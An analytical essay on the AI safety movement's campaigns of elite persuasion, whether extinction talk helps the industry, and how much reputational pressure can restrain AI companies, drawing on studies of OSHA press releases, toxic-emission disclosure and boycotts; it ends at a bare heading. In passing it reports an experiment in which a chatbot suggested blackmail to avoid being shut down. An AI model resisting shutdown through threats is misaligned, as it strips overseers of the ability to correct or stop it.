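Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money funded nonprofits and grants, and helped train people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

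In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, made an early bid for respectability by publishing an open letter that asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind signed it. The letter did not require anyone to stop or delay their work. Musk gave $10 million for the research, and that December he and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI.

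In March 2023 the same institute asked developers for a sacrifice, a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed, but Roose noted that few worked at the leading developers. No leading developer paused. Musk, who had signed, was setting up his own AI company, xAI, which he announced that July.

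The Center for AI Safety asked for much less two months later. Its one-sentence statement began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks kept it to 22 words because experts who share a general worry often disagree about the remedy. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed when the statement came out. The signatories made no commitments about their own models, and their companies kept building them.

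Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky made a far larger demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls on governments to stop the race to superintelligence. They sought out respected readers. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Fiona Hill, a former official on the White House National Security Council, both recommended the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI would cause extinction but thought the proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration.

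Soares says that he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave qualified support, and one said they had no time. He takes this as evidence that blunt speech works. But the endorsers were reacting to a written text, so their responses are better evidence about blunt arguments than about a confident manner. Soares and Yudkowsky also reached many of their other endorsers through friends of friends, and got few replies when they emailed celebrities they didn't know. Most people who work in AI declined to comment. So did most elected officials, though some praised the book privately. The people with the most direct influence over developers were therefore among the least willing to endorse it, whether because they disagreed or because they had more to lose by agreeing.

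In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, computer scientists, economists and evangelical leaders (O'Brien, 2025). Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, also signed, according to Gizmodo. So did Don Beyer, a sitting member of Congress, a few months after Soares had complained that no member would endorse the book publicly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the earlier one-sentence statement but did not sign this one, and their companies kept developing more capable models.

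Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. Leo called for legal regulation and independent oversight of AI, asked developers to slow down and reflect, and said it was "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pope calls for AI regulation, using technology for common good* (2026). He also wanted AI "disarmed", meaning freed from both commercial and military competition.

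ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* suggests that people who aren't Catholic listen to Pope Leo XIV on AI partly because he has nothing to sell, whereas most other authorities on AI are companies with products or governments with agendas. Technologists also noticed his encyclical because Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its launch. Olah said that every frontier developer, including Anthropic, worked under incentives that could conflict with doing the right thing. International Business Times UK's *Pope Leo XIV Tells Tech Giants to 'Disarm' AI* quotes him as saying, "We need informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing."

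Olah's appearance with the Pope gave the Pope some credibility in Silicon Valley and Anthropic some moral standing. *ChinaTalk* rejects the suspicion that Anthropic shaped the encyclical, noting that the text criticizes companies like Anthropic. But a company gives up little by welcoming such criticism. The Pope's position on weapons resembled the limits that Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon, but Anthropic had taken that stand three months earlier. No developer appears to have changed a model or a release date because of the encyclical.

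### Attention, governments and company conduct

The endorsements had their clearest effect on attention. The statement on superintelligence had more than 2,000 signatures when it was published, according to The Daily Beast, and later passed 70,000. Interest in the encyclical lasted beyond its first week. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley endorsed it about three months after its release (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). In November, AI insiders of several faiths and none were gathering to read it (Dulle, 2026, *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical*). Those gatherings could matter if attendees then press their employers for changes.

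Prestige doesn't persuade every audience equally. Bengio welcomed the encyclical, but Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, called it a "Bad take from the Pope", according to Mint's *'Orwell foretold in 1984'*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, agreed that AI should serve people, then asked how anyone would stop governments from using new powers over AI to censor and spy on their citizens. Respect for the speaker won his partial agreement but didn't change his opposition to regulation.

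Governments took up the language of extinction quickly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement in a speech. But the statement did not prompt all of the official interest that year. On the day it appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) noted in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that Downing Street had already invoked the risk of extinction and a White House document on AI strategy had already mentioned it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had met President Biden earlier in May. Official language is also a poor guide to what an official will do. Von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

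The effect on company conduct is harder to find. Leaders of AI companies signed letters that committed them to research or to a general sentiment, but mostly did not sign letters that would have committed them to stopping. Johnston's rule predicts this, because a letter without money or law behind it adds little to the consequences of refusing. People inside the companies did later press for restraint, in an employees' letter of July 2026 and in Amodei's essay that September on the pace of AI development.

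A signature can still help other campaigners. Once a chief executive has said publicly that AI could cause extinction, critics can hold his company to that belief, as Wiblin did when he cited Amodei's estimate of the danger against Anthropic's own bill. Prestige may also work slowly, through people who take jobs in government or on safety teams because respected scientists made the subject a reasonable career. Such effects would be nearly impossible to trace to any one letter.

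### Whether respectable concern fed the race

Convincing talented people that AI could become the most powerful technology in history also gives them a reason to build it. Some will conclude that if somebody is going to build it, a careful person should get there first. A warning can therefore attract founders, investors and staff to the work it was meant to restrain.

There is evidence for each part of this charge. According to Capital Brief, Altman said at a conference in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders pledged to be more careful than their rivals and received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the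 AI safety movement's most influential donors. Donors also paid for training that supplied the companies with staff.

Defenders of elite persuasion can answer that the race would have happened anyway. Meta's head of AI research did not join the other companies' leaders in signing the extinction statement, and Meta still raced. Language models also turned out to be worth a great deal of money, which would have drawn companies in regardless of anyone's views on extinction. If so, people worried about extinction may mainly have influenced who led the field, and an industry without them might have employed fewer people who cared about safety. This can't be tested, but founding DeepMind or OpenAI a few years later would have given safety research more time, and a careful founder may not make up for that loss once his company has to keep pace with the others.

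The charge that prestigious warnings encourage AI development is stronger against the early campaign than against the present one. In 2015, few people took advanced AI seriously, so a warning from a respected person could also suggest to investors that it was worth funding. By 2026 every large investor knew about AI, and a retired general's endorsement of the campaign was unlikely to inspire another developer.

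Closeness to the companies remains a problem. According to the report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, sees a real risk that many people in the AI safety movement are "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Campaigners who need a chief executive's signature have a reason to write something he will sign, and the one-sentence statement shows that such a text may require little of him.

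### Whether talk of extinction serves the industry

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, has published a harsher criticism, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies defend themselves by drawing attention to future harm, whereas tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence of present harm. In 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act, all of which threatened profits. Talk of the end of civilisation made those problems look small and let the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control what they had built. He thinks the executives probably saw that the story was useful and pushed it, without needing to conspire.

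As evidence, he notes that American and European papers on the risks of AI from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society, yet von der Leyen was talking about extinction by September 2023. He also points out that no executive who signed the pause letter followed it. Lazar and his co-authors similarly argued that if the company heads who signed the May statement believed that present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. They suspected that most signatories thought the danger was some way off, in which case it should not draw attention away from harms that were already happening.

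The timing in Kayser-Bril's account has another possible explanation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its abilities would have given both sincerely worried people and cynical lobbyists a reason to speak the following spring. Many of the signatories also had nothing to sell. Hinton quit Google that May to speak more freely about the dangers, which he would be unlikely to do if his aim were to protect the industry's profits. An executive who fears the technology but keeps building it may also be sincere, if he thinks that stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead.

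By 2026, political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were attacking "doomers" for impeding American progress and for promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction protects AI companies from regulation. Both may be true if such talk helps companies while it stays general but threatens them once people attach demands to it. Altman could sign a sentence about global priorities without restricting OpenAI's work, but a prohibition on superintelligence would end much of what the company is trying to do.

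Concern about the future can be respectable without crowding out concern about the present. Leo wrote about children's safety, lost jobs, inequality and weapons in one document, and few of his readers could have concluded that discrimination by algorithms was a distraction. In 2023 the most prominent speakers were company heads and computer scientists. Lazar and his co-authors wanted other people in the conversation, including those who had warned about harm to society for years but received less attention.

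### The turn to mass audiences

A decade spent persuading elite institutions did not persuade most of the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among their possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Elected officials who privately fear superintelligence have little reason to say so if their voters worry about other things.

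In 2026 several groups therefore turned to online video creators. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported creators on the condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society.

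A sponsored video still persuades through prestige, since viewers trust a presenter they have followed for years, but payment makes the endorsement harder to interpret. Hank Green, who made a sponsored video with ControlAI for his science channel, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. He wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. His video on the subject got 1.8 million views, although he was not convinced himself.

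Mass audiences also reward a different kind of speaker. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. A campaigner who wanted a retired general's endorsement would probably have kept the first title. If officials come to associate the subject with such videos, the campaign for public attention could undo some of the respectability that the earlier one gained.

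Other creators reach people whom the elite campaign missed. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora, talks about AI mostly in terms of work and jobs. Her viewers may come to support limits on AI companies without worrying about extinction. The Future of Life Institute took a similar approach in a 2026 declaration of policy priorities, which called for accountability for AI companies and drew support from labour unions, a conservative think tank, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. Such allies bring votes and members that scientists lack, but many of them would be satisfied by protections for workers and children that did nothing to slow the race to superintelligence.

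## The view that reputation is too weak without law

Sceptics usually grant that critics can embarrass an AI company into publishing a document or rewriting a contract, but they doubt that critics can make it slow down.

1. Restraint that would greatly reduce the danger from AI is expensive for the company that practises it.
2. Rivals who don't share the company's concern take whatever ground it gives up.
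3. The losses a company suffers from a bad reputation are small and short.
4. So, without law, pressure wins only what companies would have given up cheaply.

The conclusion follows if companies obey Johnston's rule, yielding only when holding out would hurt them at least as much as yielding would. Much of the support for the premises comes from Johnston and Holden Karnofsky, though both still think pressure is worth applying.

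### Eggs and AI

Johnston drew a contrast with his animal welfare campaigns at The Humane League. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs can find new suppliers within weeks or months, and it then pays a low double-digit percentage more for one ingredient. A hypothetical restaurant chain that spends $10 million a year on eggs would pay an extra $1.5 million a year if cage-free eggs cost 15% more. A moderately sized campaign can threaten to cost the chain more than that.

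Johnston found no such ceiling in AI. Google had more than 90% of the market for web search, yet it went into "code red" when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. A developer that falls slightly behind might lose its place in a technology worth far more than search.

The sceptics need only show that delay would cost a company far more than a campaign could, even though a company can't lose more than everything it has. An executive's beliefs matter here as much as the facts. If he thinks AI will be the most valuable technology in history, he will expect a short delay to cost an enormous amount, even if he is wrong.

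Karnofsky argues that restraint can matter without placing a heavy burden on companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said many undemanding measures would make AI a lot safer without making a company lose the race. One example is a filter that blocks attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Much of the work is in reducing the burden of such measures by trying an idea inside a company, finding the many ways it breaks and fixing them. He thinks the egg campaigns worked only because they had something undemanding and useful to ask for.

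If Karnofsky is right, pressure could prevent serious harm even if it won only concessions that are easy for developers to make. But he also sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy, because everyone would have to leave the race and follow the same rules.

### Rivals who would welcome a withdrawal

Karnofsky thinks too many AI developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. He therefore rejects the common view that every developer would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects its rivals would say "This is awesome!" and recruit the people who most want to win. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. His stake in Anthropic gives him an interest in believing this, since it justifies the company's staying in the race.

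The Pentagon dispute partly supports his view. Anthropic lost a contract because of its restraint, and OpenAI replaced it on a deal worth up to $200 million, so the Pentagon had hardly any time without a supplier. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, suggested that OpenAI may have helped its rival win over the public. Anthropic also gained customers, with Claude's American downloads rising by 37% on 27 February and by 51% the next day, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026).

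How much a careless rival matters depends on the type of danger. Wiblin pointed out to Karnofsky that a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can try one model after another until he finds the one with the weakest safeguards. Improving four companies out of five does little to stop him, but it can substantially reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one is about 10%. If pressure halves the risk at four of them, the total falls to about 6%.

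Wiblin gave xAI as an example of a company that seems immune to shame. Its Grok model had begun calling itself Hitler, and xAI was still hiring despite wide press coverage. Karnofsky replied that xAI was not wholly indifferent, since even it had published a safety policy and took some precautions. He conceded that it might care less than other companies, and that AI companies in general are probably more willing to ignore protesters than food companies are.

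### Pressure across borders

American campaigners have much less leverage over a Chinese developer. Most of the staff, investors and officials it depends on are in China, where an American open letter or boycott is unlikely to change many minds. Western customers can refuse its products, and Western scientists can withhold their respect, which may matter to researchers who want an international reputation. But the Chinese government has powers over the developer that none of these groups have.

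Foreign competition also weakens domestic pressure on AI developers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that a patchwork of state regulations would undermine America's lead (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). An official who accepts that reasoning may press American companies to go faster.

Law faces the same difficulty, because a statute passed in Illinois or Washington can do little to constrain a laboratory in Beijing. Altman has proposed an American-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow them. That would reward foreign developers for caution even if they didn't care what Americans think, but it would work only if they wanted American technology more than they wanted to race.

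### How much a bad reputation costs

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people, nine of whom worked in the industry, about whether AI companies involve the public in their work. One interviewee at a large company said of five years of headlines about the tech industry that "they didn't affect share price, or revenue". This is only one person's impression, and most of those years came before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. The interviews also suggest that companies can resist quite modest demands. Consulting the public costs far less than delaying a model, yet companies did little of it because it took time and money and staff weren't rewarded for it.

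The boycott of ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal probably did OpenAI little harm. Uninstalls jumped by 295%, compared with a typical daily change of 9%, but new American downloads fell by only 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. The organisers claimed that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost only about 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. The loss of revenue could have been proportionally larger if many were paying subscribers. Still, OpenAI reworded the contract and kept it, much as the sceptics would predict.

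Campaigners may do better against a company that sells many things. Jamie Harris, who had studied earlier social movements, found some evidence from anti-abortion campaigns that boycotting everything a company sells works better than boycotting one type of product from every company. He suggested that a failure of its Bing chatbot might therefore make Microsoft more vulnerable than a failure of ChatGPT would make OpenAI.

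### Why a race also makes disruption costly

Harris's more general answer to Johnston was that if losing a few months is ruinous in a race, a campaign that threatens to slow a company by that long is powerful. Johnston agreed within weeks. He wrote that the more a company values staying ahead, the more it loses by adopting safeguards, but also the more it loses from bad publicity and other setbacks. He became much less certain that any campaign would be too weak.

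Some algebra shows how far this reply goes. Let *V* be the value to the company of one month's progress and *d* the number of months' delay that critics demand. If the company refuses, it has a probability *p* of a disruption that sets it back *s* months, and it also expects to lose an amount *R* in cancelled subscriptions and the like. Under Johnston's rule it yields when

*pVs* + *R* ≥ *Vd*, or, dividing by *V*, *ps* + *R*/*V* ≥ *d*.

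As the race becomes more valuable, *R*/*V* shrinks towards zero and lost subscriptions stop mattering. The company then only has to compare the months it would lose by agreeing to critics' demands with the months it would expect to lose by refusing. Suppose critics want one extra month of safety testing, and refusing carries a 50% risk of resignations that would delay the company by three months. The company expects to lose 1.5 months by refusing, so it should agree, whether a month is worth $10 million or $10 billion. If critics want six months, the same threat isn't enough, because agreeing would delay the company by more than the 1.5 months it expects to lose by refusing.

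Pressure can therefore still work when the prize is unbounded, but critics have to threaten to delay the company, and they can't expect to win a longer delay than the one they threaten. They could win an end to frontier development this way only if they could stop it themselves.

A developer's researchers can delay its work by months, which its customers can rarely do. A few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model could have more power over the developer than millions of users. Karnofsky thinks media scrutiny may work mainly by changing how employees feel about their employer, since companies already compete for talent by claiming to care about safety.

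Estimates of how much researchers could slow AI progress differ widely. In a discussion of the 2022 proposal to frown upon massive scaling, its defender made what he called a wild guess that advanced AI might arrive five years later if 20% of researchers at the major companies refused to work on the largest models. A critic thought that nothing short of a total freeze would slow progress by more than a couple of months, because the field had so many easy improvements left that any company could pick up where another stopped. Neither had data to support their estimate. Karnofsky's remark about recruiting supports the critic, since a developer that loses its worried researchers may replace them with people who simply want to win.

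### How Illinois got its audit law

Pressure can also help produce a law, which then binds rivals who don't care about their reputations. An Illinois statute passed in 2026 shows how this can happen, though it is hard to tell how much the pressure contributed.

That April, OpenAI was backing SB 3444. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would have required developers to publish a safety plan but had no means of enforcing it. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quoted Anthropic calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and a law professor calling its approach "pretty indefensible".

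OpenAI backed away from the bill. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Lehane said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield. That is hard to reconcile with a spokesperson's defense of the bill's approach in April. OpenAI then endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315. Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to support SB 315.

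SB 315 requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check every year that they follow them. Trade groups objected that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards. Johnston, then a campaigner, had run into the same problem in 2023, when he noted that a company can't commit to an audit until somebody defines one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) argues that the law will create demand for auditors, who have until 2028 to prepare. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

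New York is a rough comparison. The NYU centre reports that legislators there dropped a similar audit requirement after heavy industry influence, though WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes New York's law as keeping a single audit. Annual audits survived in Illinois, where the two best-known developers supported the bill. Embarrassment over SB 3444 may well have made OpenAI more willing to support them. But experts had thought SB 3444 unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by abandoning it. The company also had a commercial motive, since Lehane wants states to copy one another's laws so that developers face a single standard. And the Illinois bill had unanimous support in the House, so it might have passed even if OpenAI had objected.

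The Illinois law covers careless and careful developers alike, which no boycott can do, but its penalties are weak. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers, so a developer that stood to lose hundreds of millions by obeying could pay the penalty instead.

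A weak law like this one still depends on reputation. If an auditor found that a company had broken its own safety policy, losing recruits and customers who heard about it could hurt the company more than fines would. The auditors also check only what the company has promised, and the NYU centre complains that some developers promise just that they "may" seek outside advice. Campaigners could press for firmer wording before the audits begin. A company might agree because changing a sentence is easy, and it would then have to show an auditor every year that it had kept its word.

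### What would refute the sceptics

None of this yet shows a company giving up something valuable because of its reputation alone. The sceptics would be wrong if a developer made a major concession that couldn't be explained by law, an incident or commercial interest. For example, it might hold back a finished model for several months after leading scientists condemned the release, even though no statute or investigation threatened it, there had been no recent accident, and a rival was about to launch. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't clearly qualify, because they followed attacks by its own agents.

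The sceptics can't count the losses that critics threaten as "commercial interest", because then no case could count against their view. If the scientists' condemnation led the developer's best researchers to say they would leave, and the developer delayed the model to keep them, reputational pressure would have caused the delay.

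## What public exposure has done to companies in other industries

Few companies build frontier AI, so it is hard to isolate the effect of bad publicity on them. In other industries, researchers can compare many companies that faced publicity with similar ones that did not. They have found some large effects, mostly on conduct that cost little to change.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

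The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines those that break safety rules. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever a fine reached a cut-off of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The agency's director called press releases "regulation by shaming". Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to measure the effect of the press releases.

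OSHA publicised the worst offenders, so comparing all the workplaces it publicised with all those it did not would be misleading. But a workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000. OSHA never announced the cut-off, so managers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it, and inspectors calculated fines by a set method. Which side of the cut-off such a workplace fell on was therefore close to chance. If workplaces near one fined $41,000 improve more than workplaces near one fined $39,000, the publicity is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

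A 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), sets out the calculation. Johnson counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Neighbours of workplaces just above the cut-off had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of those just below it. If press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one press release was

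0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

Workplaces near those just below the cut-off for a press release averaged 2.36 violations, and a press release reduced violations by about 73% relative to that average. Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the same site by 28% to 48%. A press release about a neighbouring workplace therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection of the workplace itself.

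The result passed several checks. Johnson found no effect at made-up cut-offs and none on workplaces in other sectors. Before 2009, the $40,000 cut-off had an effect only in the regions that already used it. Serious accidents also became rarer near workplaces just above the cut-off.

The published paper estimates that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections would have. The draft estimated 40 or more, but it counted only workplaces within 5 km. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* extend the calculation to 50 km, which probably explains most of the increase. Both estimates depend on the number of neighbouring workplaces counted, so the 73% figure is a better guide to how strongly a nearby manager responded.

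The companies OSHA named also seemed to improve, but Johnson had few repeat inspections to go on and called that evidence suggestive. Fear of disgrace is also hard to separate from fear of OSHA, since a press release reminds managers that inspectors exist. Johnson found that the named companies' neighbours improved at least as much on rules the press release hadn't mentioned, so they weren't just fixing whatever OSHA seemed to be looking for. But a manager newly afraid of inspectors might also fix violations of every kind.

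Better evidence that reputation mattered comes from labour unions. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Unionised workers could use the bad publicity to demand changes. But unions can also help workers call in inspectors, so fear of OSHA may still explain some of the improvement.

The enforcement behind OSHA's publicity was weak. The average inspection led to about $4,600 in fines, and in 2016 inspectors reached less than 1% of workplaces. The Illinois audit law could therefore still be useful despite its small fines, if the public hears what the auditors find. But OSHA was publicising breaches of detailed existing rules, such as those requiring guardrails, and AI has few rules that precise.

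### Toxic emissions and the trouble with self-reporting

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American plants had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, and the government published the figures. Although the law did not limit releases, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half over roughly a decade.

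James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This comparison is weaker than Johnson's, because those companies may have had more emissions that they could cut cheaply. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so publicity wasn't the only pressure on them.

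Researchers also dispute how much of the reported fall was real. Plants mostly estimate their releases, so a plant can report less pollution by changing how it estimates. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that companies reported. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of measurement, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some were inaccurate.

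Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but by less than the headline figure. Frontier developers could respond similarly to pressure over their system cards. If critics punish a developer for a bad test result, it can make the model safer or choose an easier test, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it did.

### Wages in Indonesian factories

In the early 1990s, campaigners accused Nike, Reebok and Adidas of profiting from sweatshops in Indonesia. *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) uses the Indonesian government's annual survey of manufacturers to study how wages changed between 1990 and 1996. It compares foreign-owned and exporting textile, clothing and shoe factories in the districts where campaigners had concentrated with the same kinds of factories elsewhere in the country.

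Real wages for unskilled workers rose by 20 to 25% more in the group that campaigners targeted. Indonesia was also raising its minimum wage steeply, after the United States threatened its trade privileges, but that affected both groups. Skilled workers, whose pay was not the campaigners' concern, got no extra rise.

The higher pay didn't cause a significant overall loss of jobs. An early version of the study, Harrison and Scorse's *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), reported that targeted factories were more likely to close, but that the surviving ones hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), found lower investment and profits at targeted companies, and more closures among small plants.

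The brands could easily afford the raise. Factory labour made up about 4% of the price of a $90 Nike shoe, or $3.60, so a 20% raise would add 72 cents, less than 1% of the price. Harrison and Scorse warn that such campaigns may achieve less in industries with thin profit margins and no famous brands.

The study's main weakness is that campaigners chose their targets. The districts with Nike's contractors may have been doing unusually well anyway, since Nike's share of the world footwear market rose by almost half during the 1990s. The data also stop in 1996, before Indonesia's currency crisis, so they can't show whether the gains lasted.

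### Which boycotts win

The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes a study by the sociologist Brayden King of 133 American boycotts against 177 companies. The boycotts were announced between 1990 and 2005 and covered by major national newspapers, and about a quarter won a concession. Few activists get that much press, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

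Companies can make quite different kinds of concessions under public pressure. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes a boycott of Toyota by Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which cost it little, and also announced a 35% increase in its minority-spending budget.

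King's earlier paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, compared boycotted companies that conceded with those that did not. Companies were more likely to concede when media coverage was heavy, especially if their reputation had recently declined. This is only a correlation, since reporters may write more about boycotts that already look likely to succeed, and the data have no equivalent of OSHA's cut-off to rule that out.

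Lost sales don't seem to be the main reason companies give in. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, in *Do Boycotts Work?*, that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. Danye Wang of the University of Iowa found much the same in store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. She thinks shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power than shoppers, according to the Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

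In King's data, share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott announcement, and by about 0.7% for each further day of national coverage. But in an earlier study of protests, which BYU summarises, King and Sarah Soule found that larger protests did not cause larger falls. These share price reactions suggest that an AI company becomes more exposed to bad publicity once it sells shares to the public, because executives can then see the damage the same day. However, a fall of 0.5% is small compared with what the company might expect to lose by delaying a model.

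Companies can also respond by improving their image instead of their conduct. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that targeted companies made significantly more public claims about their good works. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group considered indecent. Two months later, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring support for "traditional American values on television".

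King found that boycotts of companies with excellent reputations got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies without a ranking, and he advises companies with excellent reputations to concede early. If AI companies are similar, pressure should work better on those known for caution, which worry campaigners least, than on those with little good reputation to lose.

### Executives after a scandal

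For *The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), the legal scholar Brent Fisse and the criminologist John Braithwaite wrote case studies of 17 large companies that had been through scandals, and interviewed executives about what had changed. Most of the scandals did little financial damage, but the executives still hated them because they cared about their own standing and their company's good name. Most of the companies reformed some of their procedures afterwards.

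This supports the idea that reputational pressure works partly through feelings, which Johnston's cost rule leaves out. But Fisse and Braithwaite chose notorious cases and had no comparison group, and executives have a reason to tell interviewers that they learned their lesson. Many of the companies were also facing prosecutors or regulators. Fisse and Braithwaite wanted courts to be able to order publicity as a punishment, so they didn't see shame as a replacement for law.

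The reforms they described mostly changed how a company supervised its business, and the company could keep selling its main product. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer improving its internal reporting after an accident. That would be a useful concession, but a much easier one than giving up a model.

### Cages and chickens

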